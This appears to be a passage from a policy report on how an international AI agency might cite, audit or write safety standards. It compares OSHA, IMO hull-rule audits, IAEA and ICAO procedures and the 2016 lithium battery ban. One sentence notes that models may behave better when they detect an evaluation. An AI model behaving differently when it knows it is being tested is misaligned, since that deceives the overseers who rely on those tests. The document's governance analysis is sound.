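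The dated reference caused less trouble than the procedure around it. Congress had made standards easy to adopt, but only for two years, and hard to revise. An agency could avoid this by making a new edition no harder to adopt than the first. It could also give every reference an expiry date, so that its members would have to decide whether to renew it, replace it or let it lapse. But a deadlocked agency could then lose a protection that everyone wanted to keep. For the most serious hazards, it would be safer to require a vote by a certain date and keep the old edition in force until then.

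OSHA also adopted many provisions that were not written to be law. In 1978 it revoked more than 900 of them because they did little for safety. If officials had reviewed the standards clause by clause in 1971, they might have left these provisions out, but adoption would have been slower.

Regulations often cite outdated editions of standards, even routine ones. ANSI's list of the ISO standards cited in US federal regulations includes both the 2005 and 2017 editions of ISO/IEC 17025, which covers the competence of testing laboratories. A laboratory might therefore have to meet the current edition for one regulator and the superseded edition for another.

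### Who writes the next edition

If OSHA's reference had been undated, its carbon monoxide limit would have fallen when the association's did. But a private association would then have been changing federal law, and industry had some influence over it. Barry Castleman and Grace Ziem studied the association's records in 1988 and found that unpublished communications from companies had been important in setting its limits for 104 substances.

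An AI agency would take a similar risk if it required developers to pass "the current test" of the companies' planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Suppose the test allowed one dangerous answer in a thousand and the authority changed this to one in a hundred. The law of every member state would immediately allow ten times as many dangerous answers, without a vote in any of them. A sudden tightening of the test could make a company's existing models illegal before the company had time to retest them.

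The agency can keep most of the convenience of an undated reference by delaying when each new edition takes effect. A new edition might apply after 90 days unless the agency objects, which gives its staff time to read the text and companies time to prepare. If the agency does nothing, a new edition of a test method should probably apply, since researchers will keep finding faults in the old one. The limit that the test checks should stay in the agency's own rules, where no outside body can change it.

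### How the IMO audits rules that it did not write

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, sets out what the structure of a large oil tanker or bulk carrier must achieve, and accepts other organizations' detailed construction rules if they pass its audit. Its auditors later check any changes those organizations make to their rules.

The detailed rules for hulls and machinery come from classification societies, private organisations that also check designs against the rules and inspect ships during construction and in service. A shipowner usually needs a society's certificate to register a ship, and many governments authorise the societies to inspect on their behalf. In 2016, the 12 members of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) covered over 90% of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage, according to IACS's *Annual Review 2016*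 (2023). Until 2016, IMO had no direct oversight of the societies' structural rules.

The system has five tiers:

- **Tier I** contains the goals, which are part of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea.
- **Tier II** contains 15 functional requirements.
- **Tier III** is the audit.
- **Tier IV** consists of the societies' own rules.
- **Tier V** covers industry standards and codes of practice.

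The main goal is that a ship should be safe and environmentally friendly throughout its design life if properly operated and maintained. One functional requirement sets the design life at 25 years or more. Another calls for "adequate means of access" to all internal structures, so that inspectors can examine them closely and measure their thickness. The societies then have to specify what is adequate. One principle in IMO's *Goal-based standards* is that such requirements should leave no room for differing interpretations. The 25-year minimum meets that test, but "adequate" hardly does, which leaves much for the auditors to decide.

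The IMO adopted the system in May 2010, and it entered into force on 1 January 2012. It covers tankers and the usual type of bulk carrier, if they are at least 150 metres long and the owner signed the building contract on or after 1 July 2016. Two later dates make the rules harder to avoid. According to the *Report on MSC 96* by Bureau Veritas, one of the societies, the rules also cover ships without a contract whose keels were laid on or after 1 July 2017, and any ship delivered on or after 1 July 2020.

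A classification society that wants approval submits its rules with its own assessment of how they meet each requirement. The IMO's secretary-general appoints a team of experts nominated by member states. The team reviews the evidence, and the member states decide in the Maritime Safety Committee.

In May 2016, six weeks before the start date, the committee confirmed that the rules of all 12 societies conformed. The societies share much of their text, the Common Structural Rules, so the committee reviewed all the audit reports and the societies' correction plans together and made one decision for all of them, according to InterManager, an association of ship managers. The auditors had found six non-conformities in the common rules. The committee accepted these as corrected only in June 2017, according to Intercargo's *Common Structural Rules discussions at MSC 98*. For a year, therefore,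 the IMO's approval rested partly on promised corrections. Refusing approval would presumably have left shipyards with no approved rules for new tankers, so the IMO had little bargaining power.

The auditors also made milder findings, called observations, and one may matter more than some of the non-conformities. The auditors found no sign that the societies had compared the loads they calculated for a ship with data from experiments or from ships in service. The societies answered that the rules drew on long successful experience, but gave no evidence of this. In May 2015 they could not show that they had a procedure for collecting such data. Almost eleven years later, IACS (2026) reported that a project team was still working on the procedure, with no completion date and no progress since the previous year's report. The IMO approved the rules without this evidence and has not been able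 to get it since. The rules may well be sound, given that most of the world's large ships sail under the societies' rules.

The first follow-up audit, in 2018, found two more non-conformities and made four observations common to the societies. IACS's *Corrective/Improvement Action Plans submitted in response to the findings* (2018) accepted both non-conformities in principle. One was that the calculations for metal fatigue at the corners of cargo hatches needed more example ships. To correct the other, the societies had to clarify how experience with ships under construction and in service, including reports of hull failures, led to changes in the rules.

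The submission from Türk Loydu, a Turkish society outside the association at the time, raised a different problem. It was almost identical to the members' submissions because Türk Loydu had adopted their common rules and the technical reasoning behind them. The auditors thought this was probably legal but worried that an outsider would have no incentive to improve its rules after approval. IACS (2018) replied in its comments to the committee that any society may copy the published rules, but that copying them does not show it can apply them properly. An AI agency could face the same problem if a small developer copied a large one's safety policy without having the staff to carry it out.

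In 2024 the auditors examined the assumptions behind the rules. The societies had revised the standard wave data they use to calculate the forces on a hull. If the data understate the waves, a ship can satisfy every rule and still be too weak. The committee did not find enough evidence that the revision complied, according to IMO's *Maritime Safety Committee* (2024). It recommended a more detailed version and a further audit. IACS's *Comments on document MSC 109/4/1* (2024) objected that the wave data were only one of many elements in the calculation, and expressed concern about the implications for "industry self-regulation". The concern is understandable, but an audit that left out the main assumptions would be of little use.

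IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* gives the latest results, from 2026. After an audit of their rule changes from 2022 to 2024, the committee confirmed that 14 societies still complied. Biro Klasifikasi Indonesia, an Indonesian society, had corrected the 10 non-conformities from its first audit, but the auditors found a new one. One delegation doubted one of the corrections because the disputed wave data still seemed to be in use.

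These audits examine the text of the rules, not the ships. The audit team has suggested looking more closely at how societies apply their rules and at the software they use for calculations. IACS's *Comments on document MSC 111/4/2* (2026) argued that both are outside the scheme because the governments that authorise the societies already oversee how they apply the rules. The committee agreed to let a working group consider the audit process at its next session, in December 2026.

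An AI agency could use a similar arrangement to provide the public oversight that the companies' Standards Authority lacks. The agency would set the goal and the limit, the Authority or a national institute would write the test, and auditors from the member states would check that the test measured the hazard. The agency would need fewer drafters than if it wrote everything itself, but its auditors would have to understand the tests about as well as the people who wrote them.

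The agency could not copy the IMO's timetable. The IMO took six years from adopting its goals to applying them, and its auditors now check rule changes in three-year batches. Developers can release several generations of models in that time, so the agency would have to audit important changes before they took effect. The IMO could also rely on detailed rules that classification societies had refined over decades, but nobody has written such rules for some AI hazards. The agency should demand evidence that test results match results in real use before it gives its first approval, because it will have less leverage afterwards.

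### Rules that people have to pay to read

In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on the release of nickel from products that touch the skin. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell these documents. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

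The Court of Justice overturned both decisions on 5 March 2024. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, because a product that follows them is presumed to meet the law. People must be able to find out what the law requires, so the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure. It reached this conclusion even though manufacturers can often comply in other ways. By the same reasoning, people should have free access to the standard under clause B as well as clause A.

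The judgment is narrow. It concerned a request for documents that the Commission held, and the Court did not decide whether harmonised standards can be copyrighted or order anyone to publish all of them. It would not bind an international agency either, but the agency would find it hard to explain why people who could be harmed by a dangerous model should have to pay to read the rules for it. American law has moved in the same direction. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that Public.Resource.Org could post standards incorporated into federal law for non-commercial purposes.

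The cheapest remedy is a read-only copy. ANSI offers these for many of the ISO standards that US regulations cite, though readers have to install a plug-in first. A read-only copy is enough for a citizen who wants to check one requirement, but awkward for an engineer who works with the text every day. The agency could instead pay the standards body for its lost sales. To take invented numbers, if a standard sold 2,000 copies a year at 200 Swiss francs each, the agency would pay 400,000 francs a year, probably much less than it would spend writing and maintaining an equivalent.

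A body may publish its rules for free without publishing the reasons for them. The classification societies publish their common rules and some of the technical background, but they keep the self-assessments they submit to the IMO confidential. A researcher can therefore read a requirement but cannot see how the societies persuaded the auditors that it was sufficient. An agency could require a body to publish this evidence as a condition of referring to its standard, except for information that would help an attacker.

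### What trade law requires

An agency's members also have obligations under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. Under Article 2.4, a country that needs a technical regulation must use the relevant international standards, or the relevant parts of them, as a basis for it, including standards that are about to be finished. The country doesn't have to do this if the standards would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective, such as national security or the protection of human health or safety. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that serves one of these objectives and follows a relevant international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, although other countries can try to rebut this presumption.

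The leading case on Article 2.4 is *EC–Sardines*, which Peru won against the European Communities in 2002. A European regulation allowed only *Sardina pilchardus* to be sold in tins as "sardines". The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes international food standards, let sellers use the name for other species if they added a description such as "Pacific". Peru exported one of these species.

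The WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the Codex standard was relevant and that the Europeans had not based their regulation on it, since the regulation contradicted it. It also ruled that the complaining country has to prove that the standard would be effective and appropriate. Peru proved this because the evidence did not show that European consumers associated "sardines" only with *Sardina pilchardus*. The obligation to use relevant international standards as a basis applied even though the regulation dated from 1989, before the WTO existed.

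The case suggests that a country could cite ISO/IEC 42001 and add a limit on dangerous answers, because the limit would not contradict the standard. A country that ignored ISO/IEC 42001 and wrote its own rules on company processes would be in a weaker position.

Whether the agency's own text would count as an international standard depends largely on who can join the agency. In *US–Tuna II* (2012), Mexico argued that the United States should have based its conditions for labelling tuna "dolphin-safe" on the definition in the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program, to which both countries belonged. The Appellate Body disagreed, holding that an international standard has to come from a body with recognised activities in standardisation whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. New countries could join the dolphin agreement only if the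 existing parties agreed by consensus to invite them. To interpret "open", the Appellate Body relied on the WTO committee's six principles for international standards.

An AI agency that admitted countries only by invitation would probably fail this test, however good its standards were. Its members could still apply the standards, but without the presumption in Article 2.5, and if ISO had a relevant standard, they might have to justify not using it. This is a drawback of a small coalition of like-minded states, such as the eleven countries in OpenAI's September proposal. The coalition could open its membership to any country that accepts the same obligations, or it could ask SC 42 to adopt its text as an international standard.

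The practical risk is smaller than the legal one. The agreement covers goods, such as chips and robots, but a company that lets customers use its model over the internet is probably supplying a service. The WTO's agreement on services is looser, although it too refers to international standards from organisations that all members can join. The Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019, so a country that loses a case can often block the ruling by appealing.

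## Writing the agency's own standard

If an agency finds no standard worth citing, even with additions, it has to write one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has written nuclear safety standards since the late 1950s. Article III.A.6 of its Statute authorises it to "establish or adopt" safety standards, the same choice that an AI agency would face. The IAEA can therefore decide subject by subject, without asking its members to amend the treaty, and it sometimes does both at once. For example, it writes its own requirements for radiation protection but bases the dose limits on the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of scientists.

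### What the mandate has to settle

The same article limits the legal force of the standards. They apply to the IAEA's own operations and to operations that use materials, equipment or information it has supplied. They bind a country's other operations only if the country asks the IAEA to apply them or writes them into its own law. Most countries use them as a benchmark for their regulations, according to CSN (2026), Spain's nuclear regulator. A government that dislikes a passage can leave it out of its national rules, which makes the standards easier to agree on.

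The members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) accepted a stronger duty, which is to apply its standards or notify it of any difference in their own rules. An AI agency could copy this arrangement for matters such as record-keeping, where an exception in one country does little harm elsewhere. It would work badly for the security of model weights, where one exempt country would put all the others at risk. The founders would have to specify in the mandate which standards allow exceptions, and governments would probably argue hardest over the ones that don't.

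### From a proposal to a published standard

The IAEA writes standards at three levels. Safety Fundamentals state principles, Safety Requirements state what countries and operators must do to follow them, and Safety Guides recommend ways of doing it. An operator may meet a requirement by means other than those in the guide.

The IAEA's *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020) divides the work into 14 steps, the first four of which take place before drafting begins. A staff member, the technical officer, writes a proposal that explains what is missing from the existing standards. An internal committee checks it, followed by one or more specialist committees of national experts. Five of these committees cover safety (nuclear installations, radiation, transport, waste and emergencies), and a sixth covers security. Finally, the proposal goes to the Commission on Safety Standards,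 which has 25 members from the regulators of 25 countries, according to CSN (2025). Each of these bodies can send the proposal back, and it may go no further.

A current example is the standard on the design of nuclear power plants. The IAEA wrote it mainly for water-cooled reactors on land, but countries now plan reactors cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt, and some that will travel on ships. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025) proposes to sort the 82 existing requirements into three groups: those that already suit every reactor, those that need only a change of wording, and those that suit only water-cooled reactors on land. The drafters will keep the requirements in the third group and add counterparts for the other types of reactor.

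An AI agency could revise its standards in the same way when the technology changed. A duty to report incidents would apply to both a chatbot and an agent that works unattended for a week. But a limit on dangerous answers to single questions would need a counterpart for the agent, which might do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent.

Outside experts do most of the drafting. For the reactor standard, the IAEA plans ten week-long meetings with up to 20 experts, who will also work for a week between meetings. That makes up to 400 weeks of expert effort (10 × 20 × 2). The IAEA's own staff will add 110 weeks, so outsiders could supply almost four-fifths of the work.

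After an internal review and a first round in the committees, the draft goes to all member states, usually for 120 days. Each government is supposed to consult interested parties at home and send one combined set of comments. The technical officer lists every comment in a table with the response to it. If an observer organisation and a member state disagree, the state's comment takes precedence. The committees then review the draft again only to check how the drafters dealt with the comments. This limit would help an AI agency avoid the delays that newcomers caused at ISO by reopening old questions.

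The Commission on Safety Standards then endorses the text. Fundamentals and Requirements also need approval from the 35-country Board of Governors, but Guides do not. An AI agency could use a similar division to keep its tests up to date, putting the limit on dangerous answers in a requirement that governments vote on and the details of the test in a guide that experts can change sooner. But the requirement would have to oblige developers to use the current test, because otherwise they could treat the guide as optional.

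The IAEA can also amend a standard through an addendum, and reviewers then consider only the new part. One addendum can change several standards at once. This would suit an AI agency that found the same flaw in all its tests, for example that models behave better when they detect an evaluation.

Some subjects are not ready for a guide. In its long-term plan, the IAEA (2025) requires "a certain level of maturity" before work on a guide for a new topic begins, and suggests a technical report in the meantime. Limits on AI that improves itself would probably not be mature enough for a guide yet. Under the plan, the IAEA decides whether to revise a standard based on how much the change matters for safety or how fast the field is moving, rather than on the standard's age.

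### How long it takes

ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices. A state, an international organisation or one of ICAO's own expert panels can propose a new one. The Air Navigation Commission, a group of 19 experts, first reviews the proposal and then sends it to states and international organisations for comment, according to *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels* by IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers. After a final review, ICAO's Council adopts the standard by a two-thirds vote. According to *ICAO Amendment Process*, the standard takes effect about four months after the Council session unless a majority of member states disapprove. Airlines and airports may have until a later date to apply it.

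The table compares this with the IAEA's procedure and with the 18 months to three years that Roberts and Ziosi give for ISO. The middle column adds up the minimum times in the IAEA's manual. The last column lists the planned dates for the reactor-design standard, beginning with the first approval of the proposal.

| Procedure and stage | Minimum or typical time | Plan for the reactor-design standard |
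|---|---|---|
| IAEA: writing and approving the proposal | 7 months | July 2025 to March 2026 |
| IAEA: drafting | 2 to 12 months | Third quarter of 2026 to third quarter of 2028 |
| IAEA: first internal and committee reviews | 4 months | Third to fourth quarter of 2028 |
| IAEA: consulting states and answering them | 6 to 8 months | First quarter of 2029 to first quarter of 2030 |
| IAEA: second internal and committee reviews | 4 months | First to second quarter of 2030 |
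| IAEA: editing and endorsement by the Commission | 4 months | Fourth quarter of 2030 |
| IAEA: approval by the Board | 3.5 months | First quarter of 2031 |
| IAEA: publication | 1 month | Second quarter of 2031 |
| IAEA: total | 31.5 to 43.5 months | About 70 months |
| ICAO: proposal to adoption | About 24 months | – |
| ICAO: adoption to legal effect | About 4 months | – |
| ISO: total | 18 to 36 months | – |

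An intergovernmental agency is therefore not necessarily faster than ISO, and the IAEA is usually slower. The IAEA took about four years to revise its rules for transporting radioactive material. It opened the review on 5 November 2021 and published the new edition in December 2025, according to *SSR-6 (Rev. 2)* (2025) by the World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), which represents the industry. A guide on licensing nuclear installations has taken about as long. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2022) for the guide dates from March 2022, and the Commission was considering the draft in March 2026.

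The totals are not strictly comparable, because each organisation measures from a different starting point. ICAO counts from a proposal, but InterPilot (2016), the magazine of the international pilots' federation, notes that informal work on an issue can take years before a proposal is made. ICAO can also move faster on an urgent matter, as it did with lithium batteries on passenger aircraft.

Much of the time the IAEA takes to write a standard is spent waiting for people to read the papers. Staff must send these out at least two months before each of five meetings: two on the proposal, two on the draft in the committees, and one on the final text in the Commission. Together with the 120-day consultation, this takes about 14 months, or nearly half of the shortest total time. The Commission also meets only twice a year, for a few days each time, so a draft that misses one meeting may wait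 months for the next. ICAO's Air Navigation Commission normally holds three nine-week sessions a year, which probably partly explains why ICAO is faster.

The Russian nuclear regulator, Rostekhnadzor, reported in *Rostechnadzor delegation takes part in 58th meeting of IAEA Safety Standards Commission* (2025) that the Commission supported a 60-day consultation and a single stage of review instead of two in December 2025. Dropping the second reviews and holding a 60-day consultation would cut the IAEA's minimum time from 31.5 months to about 25.5. An AI agency whose committees met every month could save six more months over the four remaining meetings by sending out papers two weeks ahead instead of two months.

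That still leaves 19.5 months, with only two months for drafting, the time the IAEA allows for an addendum. A new standard on a difficult subject would take longer, so an AI agency would need a lighter procedure for urgent standards. Such procedures exist. Outside experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in less than a year.

The IAEA partly makes up for its slowness by working on many standards at once, and it published eight Safety Guides in 2024. But it has more than 130 standards, and replacing them all at that rate would take about 16 years. An AI agency should probably maintain far fewer standards of its own and focus on those that nobody else can supply.

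### Why the IAEA kept its own management requirements

When the IAEA revised its rules on how nuclear organisations should manage their work, companies in almost every industry already used ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, and thousands of auditors knew how to check compliance with it. The IAEA still published its own requirements, GS-R-3, in 2006.

The IAEA knew ISO 9001 well. It had compared the standard with its own earlier rules in *Quality Assurance Standards* (2000) and again, after ISO revised the text, in *Quality Standards* (2002). Its third comparison, *Management System Standards* (2012), compares GS-R-3 with the 2008 edition, identifies the main differences and advises organisations on what to add to ISO 9001 "to ensure that safety can be achieved". The IAEA evidently thought ISO 9001 was a useful base but that a nuclear plant could not rely on it alone.

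Two Brazilian researchers made a detailed comparison of their own. De Oliveira and Zouain (2009), in *Management System*, trace the differences to the purpose of each text. ISO 9001 is meant to satisfy customers, whereas the IAEA's aim is nuclear safety, and an organisation must meet other people's expectations without compromising it. They found several subjects in the IAEA's standards that ISO 9001 did not address:

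- **Safety culture**, meaning the shared values and habits that lead people to put safety first.
- **Grading**, which means applying stricter controls where a failure would do more harm.
- **Organisational change**, such as a merger or the closure of a department, which managers must control so that it doesn't weaken safety.
- **Self-assessment**, in addition to audits.
- **Integration**, so that nobody manages cost or output separately from safety.

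The IAEA was also stricter about independence. People other than those who did the work had to inspect and test it. A separate unit had to assess the organisation, and senior managers had to evaluate the unit's findings themselves.

ISO 9001 was more explicit in requiring organisations to validate any process whose faults appear only once the product is in use. This matters a good deal for AI because training a frontier model is such a process. An agency that writes its own management standard should therefore read the general one for useful clauses, even if it has decided not to rely on it.

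The IAEA later moved further towards safety when its Board approved a replacement for GS-R-3, called *Leadership and Management for Safety*, which puts more emphasis on senior managers. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights senior management's role in maintaining safety* quotes an IAEA deputy director general who stressed that chief executives, as well as control room staff, are responsible for putting safety first. A few years later, the IAEA's *Quality assurance and quality control in nuclear facilities and activities* (2020) observed that newer editions of some management standards were less explicit about quality assurance and control. A regulator that had cited one of these standards without specifying the edition could have lost requirements it still needed.

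ISO eventually published its own nuclear standard, ISO 19443, in June 2018, adding nuclear requirements to ISO 9001 for companies that supply products and services important to nuclear safety (Occupational Health & Safety, *New Standard Applies ISO 9001 Principles to Nuclear Industry*, 2018). It fills some of the gaps that de Oliveira and Zouain had found. The accompanying guidance (ISO, 2020) has a clause on nuclear safety culture. Nuclear Engineering International's *ISO 19443* describes how suppliers apply stricter requirements to more important components. According to the same article, a supplier has a shorter audit in each of the two years after its first audit and must renew its certificate at the end of the third year.

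ISO 19443 appeared 18 years after the IAEA's first comparison, and it covers suppliers rather than the operators of nuclear plants. An agency could therefore wait a long time for a general standards body to adapt its text to a dangerous industry. If the agency wrote its own requirements first, the standards body might later turn some of them into a form that ordinary auditors could check. In AI, the agency could write the rules for developers, and ISO could later adapt them for the developers' cloud providers and data suppliers.

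Regulators can also accept a general certificate as part of the evidence. The US nuclear regulator has not accepted ISO 9001 as sufficient for parts that matter to safety, according to NEI, the American nuclear industry's trade association. Plants still buy parts from suppliers that use ISO 9001, but first put them through further checks. NEI considers these checks effective but worries they may be too slow for the number of reactors the industry wants to build.

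ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, improves on ISO 9001 by requiring organisations to consider how their systems could affect people and society. But it was not written with the most dangerous models in mind, and the IAEA's additions suggest what else an agency might require. For example, a developer that wanted to dissolve its safety team a month before a release would first have to assess the effect on safety. The people who trained a model could not be its only testers. The chief executive would have to answer for the findings of an independent unit.

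### What an AI agency would need

The IAEA's founders wanted it to keep its permanent staff to a minimum. This works because regulators, laboratories and universities in dozens of countries employ nuclear engineers, and the IAEA can borrow them. But many of the people who best understand frontier models work for a few companies. An AI agency could borrow staff from the national institutes, but it would also need enough people of its own to run a draft test on a current model and look for ways an unsafe model could pass. Otherwise, it would have to take the drafters' word that the test worked.

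The staff would also need protection from their own governments. Under Article VII of the IAEA's Statute, staff may not take instructions from anyone outside the IAEA or reveal industrial secrets they learn in their work, and member states promise not to influence them. An AI agency could adopt this article almost unchanged.

It could not do the same with Article VIII, under which each country should provide whatever information it judges would be helpful. That would let a government withhold a dangerous model's test results because it thought the agency had no use for them. Members would have to require developers to give the agency access to models before release, including versions without the usual safeguards, and to models they use only internally. To reduce the risk of theft, the agency's staff could run their tests on the developer's premises or at a national institute. If a developer's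 home country was not a member, the agency would have to rely on the developer's consent or on its members' power to keep the model out of their markets.

Each country on the IAEA's Board has one vote, and a simple majority of those voting can adopt a standard. If all 35 vote, 18 votes are enough. Under ICAO's two-thirds rule, the same Board would need 24 votes, so 12 countries could block a standard. No single government could block an AI standard under either rule, but the two-thirds rule is probably better for a binding standard, because governments are more likely to enforce a text with broader support.

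A fair voting rule on the Board does not help if a draft never reaches it. The IAEA's committees work towards consensus, so a determined minority can delay a text for years. An AI agency could let its committees try for consensus at two meetings and then require a vote, with the objections attached to the draft. Companies would comment but not vote. A company could still block a standard by refusing access to a model the drafters needed to try out their test, which is another reason to make access compulsory.

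The most advanced countries will want more influence than the rest. The IAEA gives them this by reserving Board seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, without giving them extra votes. An AI agency could likewise guarantee a seat to countries with frontier developers.

The reactor-design standard, which will take 510 weeks of work by experts and staff, gives a rough idea of what drafting costs. At $10,000 a week (an invented figure), it would cost about $5 million. An agency with ten standards of this size, each rewritten every five years, would then spend about $10 million a year on drafting. Computing power for tests would be extra and could easily cost more than the drafting. The Statute lets the IAEA acquire its own equipment when what others offer is inadequate or comes on unsatisfactory terms, and an AI agency would need the same right for computing.

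Member states should pay for this work, since a company that paid for it could threaten to withdraw its money. They would also have to commit the money for several years. The IAEA's 35-member Board needs a two-thirds majority to set the budget but only a simple majority to adopt a standard. A similar AI agency could therefore adopt a standard with 18 votes and then fail to get the 24 it needed to pay for the tests.

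### How in-house writing goes wrong

An agency with too few experts may end up copying what the industry tells it. WNTI's consultant Pierre Malésys was delighted with the new transport rules, and reported that the IAEA had accepted many of WNTI's proposals and none of the proposals from states and international organisations that WNTI considered inappropriate. This shows how much a well-prepared industry group can achieve without a vote, though it does not show that the rules are lax. WNTI's members know how their packages behave, and Malésys describes years of meetings in which they had to persuade government experts and change their own proposals. An AI agency should worry if its staff accept a company's amendments but cannot explain the technical reason for them or cannot reproduce the result the company cites. Publishing the table of comments, with the evidence for each change, would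 help outsiders notice such cases.

Governments can also weaken a text. When they disagree about how strict a limit should be, they may settle on wording that every side can accept because it requires very little. The first sign is usually a change in the draft, such as a number replaced with "adequate" or "shall" replaced with "should". The agency's staff could count these changes between drafts and ask the committee to justify each one. Sometimes the disagreement continues. Malésys's first IAEA meeting, in 1993, was about how to classify certain low-activity radioactive material. In November 2025 the transport committee agreed that the question needed further work. If two meetings leave a disputed clause unchanged, the agency should put it to a vote or publish the rest of the standard without it.

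A new standard may also conflict with those that companies already follow. One warning sign is a draft that redefines a term ISO or NIST has already defined. Another is repeated questions from companies about which document prevails. The IAEA tries to prevent such conflicts from the start. Its proposal for the reactor standard lists 40 related publications. The IAEA also invites other intergovernmental organisations, such as the World Health Organization, to co-sponsor a standard. Co-sponsors help draft the standard and state how they will use it. An AI agency could offer the same arrangement to the ITU and extend it to ISO and the IEC.

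Finally, an agency can adopt a good standard that nobody can check. Ordinary auditors can learn fairly quickly to inspect a company's records, but a test for dangerous capabilities may need a biologist, a security clearance and a lot of computing power. The agency can find out early whether the standard can be checked by asking national institutes and private assessors to try the draft on a real model during the consultation. If none volunteers, or they cannot finish within the 60 or 120 days, there will probably be too few assessors when the standard takes effect. The agency would then have to train more assessors, simplify the test or postpone the duty.

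## Issuing a temporary standard while another body writes the permanent one

An agency that faces an urgent hazard and has no robust standard to cite can immediately restrict the dangerous activity with a rule of a page or two, and ask a standards body to work out how companies could do it safely. The restriction requires much less knowledge than the standard that replaces it, because the agency only has to know that the present precautions don't work, not which ones would.

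### The steps of the combined route

Suppose an agency learns that operators could not reliably stop a new AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own. No published standard seems to contain a test for this, so the agency could proceed as follows (all dates and numbers are invented).

1. It issues a temporary rule that no developer may let such an agent run for more than eight hours unless a person renews its permission. An inspector can check this from the developer's records.
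2. It sets a date, 12 months away, by which its members must reconsider the rule.
3. It commissions a test from a standards body and puts its requirements in writing. The test must show whether an operator can stop every running copy within five minutes, and different laboratories must get similar results. The body owes a draft after four months, laboratory trials after eight and a final text after eleven.
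4. It checks the result for robustness, as it would check any other standard.
5. Its members vote to replace the temporary rule with a reference to the new standard, renew the rule or end it.

An eight-hour limit is crude, because it would stop some harmless work and a fast agent could do a lot of damage in less time. But the agency could write the limit in a week, whereas a good test might take years to develop.

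### Why ICAO banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo

In 2016, ICAO issued a temporary standard for lithium-ion batteries, the rechargeable kind in phones and laptops, while another body worked on a permanent one. A damaged or overheated cell can go into thermal runaway, a chain reaction in which it heats itself, gives off flammable gas and sets off the cells next to it.

Fires destroyed three cargo aircraft carrying lithium batteries, in Philadelphia in 2006, near Dubai in 2010 and near South Korea in 2011. Four people died. Investigators linked the Dubai crash to the batteries, but nobody proved that batteries started the other two fires, according to ICAO's *Report of the Dangerous Goods Panel Working Group on Energy Storage Devices* (2025). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also counted 171 incidents of smoke, fire, extreme heat or explosion between 1991 and January 2016. Most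 of these involved lithium batteries, in cargo or baggage.

None of the three aircraft carried passengers, so the case for banning lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft rested mainly on FAA fire tests. *Hazardous Materials* (2019), the rule by which the US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) later brought the ban into American law, describes these tests. Passenger aircraft use halon gas to put out fires in the cargo hold, and in 2006 the FAA had concluded that halon could control a lithium-ion fire.

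Later tests changed that view. In one, researchers replaced one cell in a box of 100 with a heater and flooded the chamber with halon when flames appeared. The halon put out the flames but did not cool the cells, and thermal runaway spread through the whole box. The escaping gas was the greater danger. A cargo hold can withstand a pressure difference of about 1 pound per square inch, and the gas from six or seven fully charged cells produced a difference of 1.2 when it ignited. Such an explosion could dislodge panels in the hold and let the halon leak out.

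ICAO's experts still disagreed about what to do. *Battery Ban Recommended* (Jackman, 2016) reported that the Dangerous Goods Panel rejected a ban in October 2015. Most members thought that smaller shipments of batteries charged to no more than 30% would be safe enough and would harm trade less than a ban would. In FAA tests at that charge, thermal runaway did not spread in most types of cell. Opponents also feared that a ban would lead shippers to send batteries undeclared. The panel did recommend that an outside standards body write a performance standard for battery packaging as a priority.

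ICAO's airworthiness experts, by contrast, found the risk to passenger aircraft unacceptable. In January 2016 the Air Navigation Commission sided with them and recommended a ban. PRBA, the rechargeable battery industry association, called this "an unprecedented departure from ICAO's procedures".

The Council adopted the ban on 22 February 2016, and it took effect 39 days later, on 1 April. An ordinary ICAO standard takes about two years. The Council acted faster by using an addendum, which changes the rules for dangerous goods between regular editions. ICAO (2016) described the ban as an interim measure until the packaging standard was ready, which it expected by 2018.

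The ban was also narrow. It covered only batteries shipped on their own, so airlines could still carry batteries packed with or inside equipment, and passengers could still bring their phones. Cargo aircraft could carry batteries on their own if the charge was no higher than 30%. ICAO's *Amendment to the Technical Instructions for the Safe Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2016) set no expiry date for the ban and made its end depend on controls, including the packaging standard, that would establish "an acceptable level of safety".

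### How a two-year wait became more than ten

SAE International, a private body that writes engineering standards for vehicles and aircraft, formed a committee in March 2016 to write the packaging standard at ICAO's request. The committee had about 200 members from aircraft, battery and packaging manufacturers, airlines, regulators and laboratories. *SAE G27 Committee Update* (Ferguson and Johnson, 2024) reports that about 75 members took an active part and about 40 could vote. The committee held monthly calls and met in person about three times a year.

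The expected date changed repeatedly. ICAO's panel planned to discuss how it could use the draft in the 2021–2022 edition of its rules, according to an agenda from the Latin American Civil Aviation Commission (LACAC, 2021). ICAO later rescheduled the packaging rules for January 2027. SAE issued its standard on 8 October 2024, about eight and a half years after the committee began and about six years later than ICAO had expected.

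In SAE's test, a laboratory slowly heats one cell in a package until the cell goes into thermal runaway or reaches 375 °C. It then checks that no dangerous flames or fragments escape, that the outside of the package stays too cool to ignite anything nearby, and that the vapours do not catch fire. Manufacturers can use a lighter package if the cells are safer.

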